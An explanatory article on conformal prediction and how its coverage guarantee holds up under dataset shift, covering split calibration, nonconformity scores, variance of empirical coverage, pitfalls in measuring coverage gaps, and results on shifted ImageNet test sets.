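# How conformal prediction's coverage holds up on real dataset shifts

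## Conformal prediction and the assumption behind its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. For example, a classifier returns two or three candidate diseases instead of one, and a model that forecasts delivery times returns an interval around 32 minutes instead of that single figure. The user picks the guaranteed rate in advance, say 90%. This rate is called the nominal coverage and written 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces that history and sets out the theory.

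The guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one, and for any data distribution, but it assumes that the cases used to tune the prediction sets are statistically interchangeable with the cases the sets are later applied to. Deployment often breaks this assumption, because hospitals buy new scanners, seasons change and customers move.

### From a model to a prediction set

The version in most common use is split conformal prediction. It has four steps.

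1. Train the model on one part of the labeled data and set the other part, n cases, aside. These are the calibration data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. Compute it for the true answer of every calibration case.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
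4. For a new input, compute the score of each candidate answer. Every candidate at or below the threshold goes into the prediction set.

Suppose a courier firm has a model of delivery times and uses the absolute error in minutes as its score. On ten held-out deliveries, the sorted errors are 0.5, 1.2, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1, 3.8, 4.6, 5.5, 7.0 and 11.3. For a nominal coverage of 80%, 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest error is 7.0. A new delivery with a forecast of 32 minutes therefore gets an interval from 25 to 39 minutes. At 90% the rule picks the tenth error, 11.3, and the interval widens to between 20.7 and 43.3 minutes. At 95% the rule requires an eleventh error, but there are only ten, so the threshold becomes infinite and the interval includes every possible time. This amounts to an abstention, because the interval is always correct but useless to the customer. A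 finite interval at 95% requires at least 19 calibration cases.

The calibration data have to be separate from the training data. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so the training cases get lower scores, and a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new cases.

### Scores for classes and for intervals

The guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines the size and shape of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

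Three scores recur in classification, all computed from the classifier's class probabilities. THR (for "threshold"; also called LAC or TPS) is one minus the probability of the candidate class, so the set holds every class whose probability is above a single threshold. It generally gives the smallest sets. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) argued in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that its weakness is applying the same threshold to easy inputs, where one class has nearly all the probability, and hard ones, where many classes share it. Coverage therefore tends to be lower on the hard inputs.

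Their alternative, APS (adaptive prediction sets), ranks the classes from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to and including the candidate. In its usual form, APS counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, because including whole classes can overshoot the nominal coverage. If the top class has a true probability of 0.6 and the nominal coverage is 50%, always returning that class would cover 60% of such cases. The randomized rule therefore returns an empty set one time in six, which lowers coverage to 50%.

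RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty of λ to a class's APS score for each place the class ranks below a cutoff rank, k_reg. The penalty excludes the long tail of improbable classes that APS can include. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports almost exact coverage for both scores and much smaller sets for RAPS. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Kasa and Taylor set λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2 for one group of networks. The table applies those values to an invented input with five classes and omits the randomization.

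| Rank of class | Probability | THR score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Each score needs its own calibration. For example, if the thresholds were 0.80 for THR, 0.96 for APS and 1.00 for RAPS, the THR set would hold two classes, the APS set four and the RAPS set three.

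For numerical answers, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the forecast and the true value, as in the courier example. Every interval is then twice the threshold wide, whether at night or at rush hour. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) introduced a method, CQR, that lets the width vary. The model predicts a low and a high quantile for each input, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is the larger of two differences: the lower quantile minus the true value, and the true value minus the upper quantile. It is positive when the true value lies outside the predicted range and negative when it lies inside. Calibration then moves both ends outward by the threshold. If the model gives 25 to 35 minutes at night and 20 to 60 at rush hour, a threshold of 3 turns these into 22 to 38 and 17 to 63. If the model's ranges are too wide, the threshold is negative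 and calibration narrows them.

### What exchangeability guarantees

Random cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects the odds for the next. Conformal prediction requires the n calibration cases and the new test case to be exchangeable together.

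The proof of the guarantee is short. Applying one fixed score function to n+1 exchangeable cases gives n+1 exchangeable scores. If there are no ties, the test score has each rank from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1). The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the test score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This is the same as the test score ranking k or lower among all n+1 scores, which has probability k/(n+1). That probability is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the probability.

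In the courier example, with a target of 80%, the coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. The rule uses n+1 instead of n because taking the eighth of the ten errors, which looks like the 80% point, would have given coverage of only 8/11, or about 73%.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model increases set size (the average number of answers in a set, or the average width of an interval) but doesn't reduce coverage. However, the coverage probability is averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the test case, so coverage with any single calibration set will be somewhat above or below the nominal rate. Measuring it on a finite test set adds more noise.

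The guarantee also requires the score function to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, so picking the better of two models by their calibration error voids it. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that a random split of one dataset makes calibration and test cases exchangeable by construction. Good coverage on such a split confirms that the code works, but it is no evidence that coverage will hold on data collected later.

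### An average over all cases

The proof guarantees marginal coverage, the rate averaged over all test cases. Exchangeability does not guarantee class-conditional coverage, the rate among cases of one true class. The threshold comes from the pooled scores of all classes, but the score of a test case from a given class is a draw from that class's scores, which may be much higher than the pooled scores.

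In a hypothetical clinic, 95% of patients with a fever have a cold and 5% have influenza. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 93% of the colds and 33% of the influenza cases, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33%, which is 90%. The sets meet a 90% coverage guarantee even though they miss about two-thirds of the influenza cases.

Real data can be this imbalanced. Kasa and Taylor calibrated the three classification scores on PlantNet-300k, a set of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. Marginal coverage was 0.90, the target rate, but between 43% and 74% of the species fell below it, depending on the model and the score. Some of those shortfalls are due to chance, since a species with one test image can only have coverage of 0 or 1. But chance does not systematically lower the unweighted average of the species' coverage rates,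 and that average was only 0.46 to 0.74.

In principle, using a separate threshold for each class fixes this. Each class needs roughly 1/α calibration cases, and a class with fewer is included in every prediction set.

### What a shift does to coverage

Here, the source is the data used for calibration, and the target is the data the predictor is then applied to. Calibration fixes a threshold, t, and the prediction set for a target case contains the true answer when that answer's score is at or below t. Coverage on the target is therefore F_target(t), where F_target is the cumulative distribution function of the true answers' scores on the target. The corresponding value on the source, F_source(t), is about 1−α.

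The coverage gap is nominal coverage minus empirical coverage, the share of test cases whose set contained the true answer. With enough data, it equals F_source(t) − F_target(t). Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, define it the same way but drop the sign, which is useful because it shows whether coverage is below or above the nominal level.

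Suppose the model's residuals on the source follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The absolute residual is below 1.645 in 90% of cases, so with plenty of calibration data t is about 1.645. Now suppose the distribution of residuals changes on the target while t stays fixed.

| Residuals on the target | Coverage at t = 1.645 | Coverage gap, in points | Threshold that would give 90% |
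|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 (no shift) | 90% | 0 | 1.645 |
| Mean 0, spread 1.5 | 73% | 17 | 2.47 |
| Mean 1, spread 1 | 74% | 16 | 2.28 |
| Mean 0, spread 0.8 | 96% | −6 | 1.32 |

Coverage in the second row is the chance that a standard normal variable falls within 1.645/1.5, or 1.10, of zero. In the third row, it is the chance that the variable falls between −2.645 and 0.645. The two coverages are almost the same, but they have different causes. In the third row, the spread of the model's errors is unchanged but its forecasts are biased in one direction, so subtracting the bias would restore 90% coverage at the old interval width. Restoring 90% coverage in the second row requires wider intervals or a better model.

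The last row shows the opposite error. The target is easier than the source, so the intervals are a quarter wider than necessary and coverage exceeds the nominal rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two cases for data that drift over time, with under-coverage when the variance grows and over-coverage when it shrinks. The paper adds that nobody can tell in advance which to expect without further assumptions.

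Setting a stricter nominal rate does not prevent undercoverage. At 99%, the source threshold is 2.576, and the spread of 1.5 reduces coverage to 91%. The shortfall is 8 percentage points, compared with 17 at a nominal rate of 90%. However, the miss rate rises more than eightfold, from 1% to 8.6%, while at 90% it does not quite triple.

Coverage depends on the distribution of scores, so the same change in the data can reduce coverage more for one score than for another. In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated conformal predictors to 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs and applied them to drawings of the same kinds of object. APS covered 64% of the drawings, while THR and RAPS, which produce smaller sets, covered 38%.

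### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose the courier firm signs up restaurants and now makes most of its deliveries at rush hour, though rush-hour traffic is no worse than before. If its fixed-width intervals cover 97% of quiet-hour deliveries and 69% of rush-hour ones, overall coverage falls from 90% when a quarter of deliveries are at rush hour to 77% when 70% are. If the change in the input mix is known, importance weights on the calibration scores can correct for it.

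Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In the clinic example, an epidemic raises influenza from 5% to 40% of fever patients, while each disease looks the same as before. Coverage falls from 90% to 69% only because the diseases' weights in the average change. Uneven coverage across classes can therefore stay hidden in the average until the class frequencies change. A predictor that reached the target coverage in every class would keep it under any label shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the same holds for covariate shift if coverage is right at every input. Coverage at every input generally cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the data.

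In a conditional shift the relation of answer to input itself changes. The city closes a bridge, and the same route at the same hour takes ten minutes longer. One of the engineering cases that Lawal and colleagues study is a turbofan engine with a fault mode absent from the training data, where familiar sensor readings may go with a different remaining life. Inputs alone need not show any trace of such a change, so reweighting them cannot be relied on as a cure. (Label shift, strictly, also alters this relation, since a fever points more strongly to influenza during an epidemic, but it does so in a way that a change of class frequencies fully describes.)

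Experimenters can simulate a pure covariate shift by selectively resampling a dataset. Natural shifts, which arise when data is collected or used, are seldom of one pure kind and are harder to classify. Yilmaz and Heckel cite ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers followed the original ImageNet procedure. All the standard classifiers still lost accuracy on it, and Yilmaz and Heckel doubt that covariate shift accurately models what changed.

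Barber and colleagues proved that the coverage gap cannot exceed an average of total variation distances between the original data and the data with the test case and one calibration case swapped. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. The limit can be much larger than the actual gap. For the normal residuals with a spread of 1.5, their result for independent data allows a gap of about 35 points, but the true gap is 17. Xu and colleagues explain that the limit can be loose because total variation counts differences between two score distributions wherever they occur, while coverage depends only on the cumulative probability at the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) derives generally tighter limits from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution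 functions.

Computing either limit for a deployment requires knowing the target's scores, and anyone who knows those can compute the coverage directly. The loss of coverage therefore has to be measured, and it can be large. Lawal and colleagues tested prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% on seven engineering datasets. After a random split, conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases. When the target lay beyond the range of the training data or in a new operating regime, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods, conformal and other, that always return a finite interval.

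## How to measure coverage on shifted data

Measuring a loss of coverage requires labeled cases from both the source and the target. The calculation is a simple count, but coverage can vary by several percentage points without any shift, and a badly designed comparison can create or hide a gap.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, the score function and the threshold. Store the scores of all source and target cases for later steps.
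2. Apply the threshold to held-out source cases and check that coverage is close to nominal.
3. Apply the same threshold to the target cases.
4. Record set size next to coverage for both.
5. Repeat with new random splits of the source data into calibration and test cases.
6. Fit a second threshold on part of the labeled target data, test it on the rest, and use the result as an upper reference.

Kasa and Taylor followed the first five steps in their ImageNet tests. They fitted the threshold on half of the validation images and checked it on the other half, where average coverage over ten splits was between 89.8% and 90.0%. They then applied it to the shifted images. Sharma and Dutta (2026) added the sixth step in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, an audit of vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to text descriptions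 of the classes.

The check on held-out source data is meant to catch programming errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends at least 100 random splits, which takes little compute because the stored scores only need to be reshuffled. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, mean coverage over 100 splits has a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, so a mean of 89% would point to a bug.

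Coverage has to be read together with set size because larger sets always raise it. For intervals, Lawal and colleagues combine the two in the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus, if the interval misses the true value, 2/α times the distance from that value to the nearer end. At 95% nominal coverage, α is 0.05, so a 20-minute interval that misses by 3 minutes scores 20 + 40 × 3 = 140. Lower scores are better, but a method can score well and still have poor coverage. Under a mild shift, the method with the best average rank covered only 81% of cases because its intervals were narrow.

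Coverage and average size can mislead even when reported together. Suppose a courier's forecasts are always wrong by 9 to 10 minutes, with errors spread evenly over that range. An interval of ±9.9 minutes covers 90% of deliveries. Giving a random nine in ten customers an interval of ±10 minutes and the rest an empty interval also covers 90%, but reduces the average width from 19.8 minutes to 18. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that randomized sets can shrink the average size in this way while keeping the same coverage. It recommends also reporting how much the sets change from run to run and, where relevant, coverage by group.

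The threshold from the sixth step shows how the existing model could perform if recalibrated with target labels. Suppose the courier's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes at home and 7.5 minutes in a new city, the same increase that cut coverage from 90% to 73% in the previous section. The source threshold gives intervals 16.4 minutes wide in both places, so set size doesn't reveal the drop in coverage. A threshold fitted in the new city restores 90% coverage with intervals 24.7 minutes wide. If customers will accept that width, the firm only needs a new threshold; otherwise it needs a better model. The firm must test the new threshold on target cases not used to fit it, since a threshold covers about 90% of its own calibration cases by construction.

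### How much coverage varies without a shift

With an unlimited number of source test cases, the coverage of a frozen predictor would be F_source(t), the share of source scores at or below the threshold t. This share depends on which calibration cases happened to set t. If there are no ties, F_source converts the n calibration scores into n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Since t is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, coverage is the k-th smallest of these uniform numbers. It therefore follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, with

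mean = k/(n+1) and variance = k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

These formulas include neither the model nor the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are ties, the Beta distribution is a lower bound, so coverage tends to be higher.

For a nominal coverage of 90% and 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is 0.95 points. Coverage is then usually between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider good enough for most purposes. With 50 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 4.1 points, and about one calibration set in 25 gives coverage below 82% even without any shift. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated that a user needs 90 calibration cases to have a 90% chance of coverage within 5 points of a nominal 90%. The same chance of coverage within 1 point requires 2,429 cases, and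 within half a point, 9,733.

A finite test sample adds binomial error. If true coverage is c, this error has a standard deviation of √(c(1−c)/m) for m independent test cases. Marques derived that, for exchangeable data, measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution exactly, with a variance equal to the Beta variance above multiplied by (n+m+1)/m. The table gives the resulting standard deviations, in percentage points, for 90% nominal coverage and no shift.

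| Calibration cases | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The smaller of the two samples limits the precision. With 50 calibration cases, going from 1,000 to 10,000 test cases achieves almost nothing.

Results on real data are similar. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of language models that answer exam questions as a group, repeated its calibration on 20 random splits into halves in each of eight subjects. At a nominal coverage of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage across splits was between 1.1 and 2.4 points. In economics (n = 422) it was 2.3 points, and the formula gives 2.1 for halves of that size. In chemistry (n = 566) it was 1.3, and the formula gives 1.8.

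A shift changes both sources of noise. It multiplies the calibration noise by roughly the ratio of the target's score density to the source's at the threshold. In the courier example this ratio is 1.41, so with 1,000 calibration cases the calibration noise rises from 0.95 points to 1.3. The binomial noise, at 73% coverage and 1,000 test cases, is 1.4 points. The two combine to 1.9 points, about one-ninth of the 17-point gap.

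When the coverage gap is smaller, target coverage should be compared with coverage on held-out source cases as well as with the nominal rate. Suppose a predictor with a nominal rate of 90% is calibrated on 50 cases, and it covers 86.5% of 1,000 held-out source cases and 84% of 1,000 target cases. Target coverage is 6 points below the nominal rate, but the threshold was already too low on the source data, which accounts for 3.5 of those points. The remaining difference of 2.5 points has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so it is weak evidence of a shift. More source calibration data would probably close most of the 6-point gap.

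### The worst of many classes

The lowest measured coverage among many classes is biased downward, because the worst class in a sample is often an unlucky one. If a predictor covers each of 1,000 classes at exactly 90%, and each class has 50 test images, then by chance 38% of the classes will have measured coverage below 90%, and the lowest will typically be 74%. Counting the classes below the nominal rate is therefore almost useless at this sample size.

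Sharma and Dutta simulated how low the worst class's coverage can fall by chance. For each class with at least five test images, they drew the number of covered images from a binomial distribution with a 90% success rate and the class's actual number of images, then recorded the lowest coverage across the classes. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the 2.5th percentile of the minimums as a floor. The floor is about 70% with 50 images per class and 79% with 150. With a valid predictor, almost no class would fall below the floor, but on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%.

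The floor depends on the success rate used in the simulation. Marginal coverage on those drawings was about 86%, and simulating at that rate lowers the floor for 1,000 classes of 50 images from 70% to 64%. In that simulation, a uniform drop would put only about 0.1% of classes below 70%, so most of the classes that Sharma and Dutta counted have low coverage for class-specific reasons.

Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, always simulates chance variation at the method's own marginal coverage, which separates uneven coverage from a general loss of coverage. The study covers regression and groups test cases into quarters by predicted value. The smallest dataset had 437 metal-fatigue samples, 88 of them for testing, so each group held about 22. At that size, chance alone puts the worst group 6.1 to 9.6 points below a method's average, depending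 on the method, which is between a third and two-thirds of the observed shortfalls. On the two largest datasets, with more than 20,000 cases each, the shortfall from chance was about 1 point. Two conclusions of an earlier study of the fatigue samples, including a negative assessment of CQR, no longer held after the correction.

### Label spaces that do not match

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, two shifted versions of ImageNet, each contain only 200 of its 1,000 classes. Kasa and Taylor tested on them using a threshold calibrated on all 1,000. This changes the mix of classes as well as the images, and the 200 classes may be easier or harder to classify than average even in ordinary photographs. Sharma and Dutta instead calibrated and tested on the same 200 classes and had the models choose only among those. Set sizes from the two designs are not comparable, because a set drawn from 200 candidates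 has a lower maximum size.

Changing the number of candidate classes between calibration and testing can also change coverage. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on ordinary photographs with 250 candidate classes and then extended the list to 1,000, though the true class was always one of the original 250. THR coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80% because the added classes took up some of the probability. APS coverage fell by at most 3.7 points. A shift study with this mismatch could therefore report a THR coverage gap of 10 points or more even if the images had not changed.

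Cutting the list from 1,000 candidates to 200 has the opposite effect, because it raises the probability of every remaining class. This raises THR coverage and can hide a real gap. Scoring held-out source cases from the target's classes with the target's list of candidates reveals either error. If coverage on these cases already differs from the nominal level by more than the noise, the labels are at least part of the cause.

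### Rows from the same patient or engine

Many datasets contain several rows from the same unit, such as repeated scans of a patient or successive sensor readings from an engine. If a random split puts some of a unit's rows in the training data and others in the calibration data, the calibration cases will be easier than cases from a new unit, and the threshold will be too low.

Lawal and colleagues calibrated prediction intervals for remaining engine life on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of turbofan engines that run until they fail. They calibrated once on whole engines and once on randomly chosen rows, and tested both on new engines without any shift. The nominal coverage was 95%. Compared with calibrating on whole engines, calibrating on rows lowered coverage by 2 to 6 points and made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower. For fixed-width intervals, it lowered coverage from 96% to 90%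 overall and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining life.

A test set of random rows would have missed this failure, which appears only on held-out units, because its rows would also have come from engines in the training data. The target data in a shift study usually comes from new units, so if the source data is split by row, the whole loss of coverage looks like an effect of the shift.

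Correlated rows also make the noise larger than the values in the table above. In the extreme case where all rows of an engine are covered or missed together, 10,000 rows from 50 engines carry no more information about coverage than 50 independent rows. Resampling whole engines or patients instead of rows gives a realistic error estimate.

### Coverage on answered cases only

Some methods abstain, by returning an infinite interval, when the calibration data have too little in common with a new input. Suppose a method answers 100 of 1,000 cases and its intervals contain the true value in 80 of them. Its coverage is 80% on the answered cases and 98% if the 900 infinite intervals count as correct, but neither figure measures how often the method gave no usable answer, which was in 90% of cases.

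Lawal and colleagues report coverage on the answered cases, the abstention rate and the number of answers. The number of answers matters because it can be very small. On one of their datasets, a method answered about eight target cases per run, and the binomial standard deviation for eight cases at 90% coverage is 11 points.

The same care applies when a user sets aside inputs with large prediction sets and acts on the rest. Sharma and Dutta point out that this selection changes the population, so the original guarantee does not apply to the remaining cases.

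### Many splits of one dataset

An interval computed over random splits measures how much the result depends on the split, not how coverage would differ on another collection of drawings or in another hospital. Sharma and Dutta give this warning about their own intervals. The interval for the mean shrinks as the number of splits grows, even with no new data. Boruah adds that 50 splits of one dataset overlap heavily, so intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow even for that dataset.

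Lawal and colleagues ran five random seeds on each of seven datasets, which gave 35 pairs of results with and without shift. They take a statistically significant result on these pairs as evidence that the drop in coverage recurs across runs on the same seven datasets. For a claim about engineering data in general, the sample size is seven, and the results for each dataset are more informative than a p-value.

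### Tuning on the target

Using target coverage to choose the score, the model settings or the nominal rate means fitting to the target labels, so the reported coverage is too favorable for a predictor that is supposed to work without them. In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, the choice of one component of a Gaussian process model changed coverage under severe shift by up to 47 points in either direction. They therefore selected all settings on source data, as a user would have to before deployment.

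If target labels are available for tuning, reserving some of them for a single final test helps detect overfitting. Coverage that is close to nominal during tuning but drops on the reserved cases by more than the binomial error suggests that the tuning overfitted the sample.

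## Coverage on shifted versions of ImageNet

ImageNet is well suited to measuring the effect of a shift because several groups have built new test sets for its classes. A researcher can calibrate once on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then apply the same threshold to new photographs, drawings or blurred images. The drop below the 90% coverage target ranges from zero to almost 90 percentage points, depending on the images, the score and the network.

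### The test sets

| Test set | Classes | Contents | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure | Small natural shift |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Sketch-like images of the same kinds of object | Natural shift in style |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures | Natural shift in style |
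| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified | Natural images, selected for difficulty |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | The ordinary test images with noise, blur, weather or digital effects at five severities | Simulated shift |
| BREEDS | 13, 17 or 30 | Ordinary ImageNet images in broad classes, with different subtypes in source and target | Change of subtypes, made by experimenters |

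One of the BREEDS datasets, Living-17, has a class for domestic cats. Its source images show tiger cats and Egyptian cats, and its target images show Persian and Siamese cats. The label and the style of photograph stay the same, but the breeds are new. Yilmaz and Heckel group BREEDS with the natural shifts, although an experimenter assigns the breeds to source and target.

The coverage results remove most of the doubt about whether ImageNet-V2's distribution differs from the original. Kasa and Taylor caution that a shift is hard to establish because the dataset's makers were trying to reproduce the original distribution. But with 25,000 calibration images and 10,000 exchangeable test images, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and the measured gap with THR is 9 points.

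### Six networks under one threshold each

Kasa and Taylor ran the first large study of these test sets in 2023. They calibrated THR, RAPS and APS to 90% coverage and averaged the results over the ten splits from the previous section. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and four transformers. Two of the transformers were ViT models, which were trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, and two were DeiT models, which were trained only on ImageNet. The table gives the results, in percent, for the least and most accurate of the six networks.

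| Test set | Network | Accuracy | THR coverage | RAPS coverage | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | ViT-B | 85 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 63 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ViT-B | 74 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 36 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet-R | ViT-B | 57 | 58.1 | 67.9 | 83.6 |
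| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet-A | ViT-B | 43 | 48.6 | 63.6 | 80.3 |

THR coverage on ImageNet-V2 was between 80.5% and 81.5% for all six networks. The miss rate therefore nearly doubled, from 10% to about 19%, even though the new photographs were meant to match the original ones.

Coverage on ImageNet-C depends heavily on the type of corruption and its severity. When the images lost contrast, THR coverage for ResNet-50 fell from 81% at the lowest severity to 75%, 63%, 30% and then 7% at the highest. Coverage for ViT-B fell from 85% to 28%. Changes in brightness reduced coverage much less, and ResNet-50's coverage was still 76% at the highest severity. Kasa and Taylor also laid a translucent watermark over the ordinary test images, which reduced THR coverage to 66% for ResNet-50 but only to about 86% for ViT-B.

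Yilmaz and Heckel measured coverage under two further shifts at the same nominal rate. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, as reported above, coverage was 64% with APS and 38% with THR or RAPS. On Living-17, APS covered 68% of the target images. These are ordinary photographs with labels the network was trained on, so new breeds alone can lower coverage by 22 points. They used a small network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch on the source breeds, and coverage might have fallen less with a stronger one.

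### Why larger sets lose less coverage

APS kept the most coverage in all these comparisons and returned the largest sets. A shift tends to push the true class down the network's ranking, and a set that extends far down the ranking is more likely to still include that class.

The scores also respond differently when a network becomes less certain. Suppose that after calibration THR keeps every class with a probability of at least 5%, and APS, without randomization, adds classes from most to least probable as long as their total probability is at most 95%. For a clear photograph, the network assigns 80% to one class and 10%, 4% and 2% to the next three. THR keeps two classes and APS keeps three. For a puzzling drawing, the network assigns 6% to the top class and 1% to each of 94 others. THR now keeps one class, and APS keeps 90. If the drawing's true class ranks tenth, only APS includes it.

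The probabilities sum to 1, so a THR set with a 5% cutoff can hold at most 20 classes. With a penalty of 0.1 for each rank below the second and a threshold of 1, RAPS excludes every class ranked twelfth or lower, however uncertain the network is.

In Kasa and Taylor's tests of ViT-B, coverage on ImageNet-R was 84% with APS, 68% with RAPS and 58% with THR. The average APS set grew from 4.6 classes on ordinary photographs to 27.5 on ImageNet-R, and the average RAPS set grew from 1.5 to 3.2. The average THR set shrank from 1.19 classes to 0.95, so a user watching set sizes would have had no warning of the low coverage.

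The advantage of APS comes mainly from its larger sets. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) reports results for both scores on a version of CLIP, a vision-language model. Both reach 90% coverage on every test set, evidently because the calibration images came from that same test set. On ImageNet-V2, THR's sets average 9.2 classes and APS's average 25.2. On ImageNet-A, the averages are 31.2 and 41.6. THR therefore gives the same coverage with fewer classes when the right threshold is known, but APS is more useful when it isn't, because its sets grow without recalibration.

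That growth can be excessive. On the low-contrast images, DeiT-B with APS averaged 98.4% coverage and 216 classes per set across the five severities. Set size also depends on how the network was trained. DeiT-S and ViT-S are both 81.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, but their APS sets there average 91 and 4.5 classes, respectively. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S covered 90.1% of images with 133 classes per set, while ViT-S covered 87.2% with 8.

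Kasa and Taylor also tested conformal training, which simulates calibration inside each training batch and penalizes large sets. They retrained a ResNet-50 this way and compared it with a normally trained one at a nominal coverage of 99%. Average set size on ordinary photographs fell from 32.2 classes to 29.9, and accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. On ImageNet-V2, both models covered 97% of cases, so their miss rate was three times the nominal 1%.

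### How coverage follows accuracy

Kasa and Taylor found that more accurate networks generally have higher coverage under shift, but the size of the effect depends on the score. The effect is small with THR. ViT-B is 11 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2 but has no more coverage. On ImageNet-R, it is 21 points more accurate and its coverage is 8 points higher.

Calibration gives more accurate networks smaller prediction sets. On ordinary photographs, ViT-B needs an average of 1.2 classes per set to reach 90% coverage, while ResNet-50 needs 2.1. When a shift makes ViT-B's top-ranked class wrong, the set seldom contains another class. On ImageNet-R, its coverage is therefore 58.1%, barely above its accuracy of 56.8%. ResNet-50's coverage is 14 percentage points above its accuracy because its sets are larger. A user who switches to a more accurate network and recalibrates on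 source data should expect smaller sets, but not necessarily a smaller coverage gap.

The effect looks stronger with RAPS, and Kasa and Taylor describe the relation between accuracy and coverage as nearly linear. However, they used different RAPS settings for the two kinds of network, with a penalty of 0.01 beyond the fifth rank for the ResNets and 0.1 beyond the second for the transformers. These settings may explain part of the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B. Among the four transformers, RAPS coverage on ImageNet-V2 stayed between 83% and 84% while accuracy ranged from 70% to 74%. On ImageNet-R, the relation also holds among the transformers, whose coverage rose from 59% to 68% as accuracy rose from 46% to 57%.

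### Photographs selected because a network fails on them

ResNet-50's coverage of 3% on ImageNet-A is the lowest THR result in the study, partly because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A prediction set for such an image can contain the true class only if it includes more than the network's top choice.

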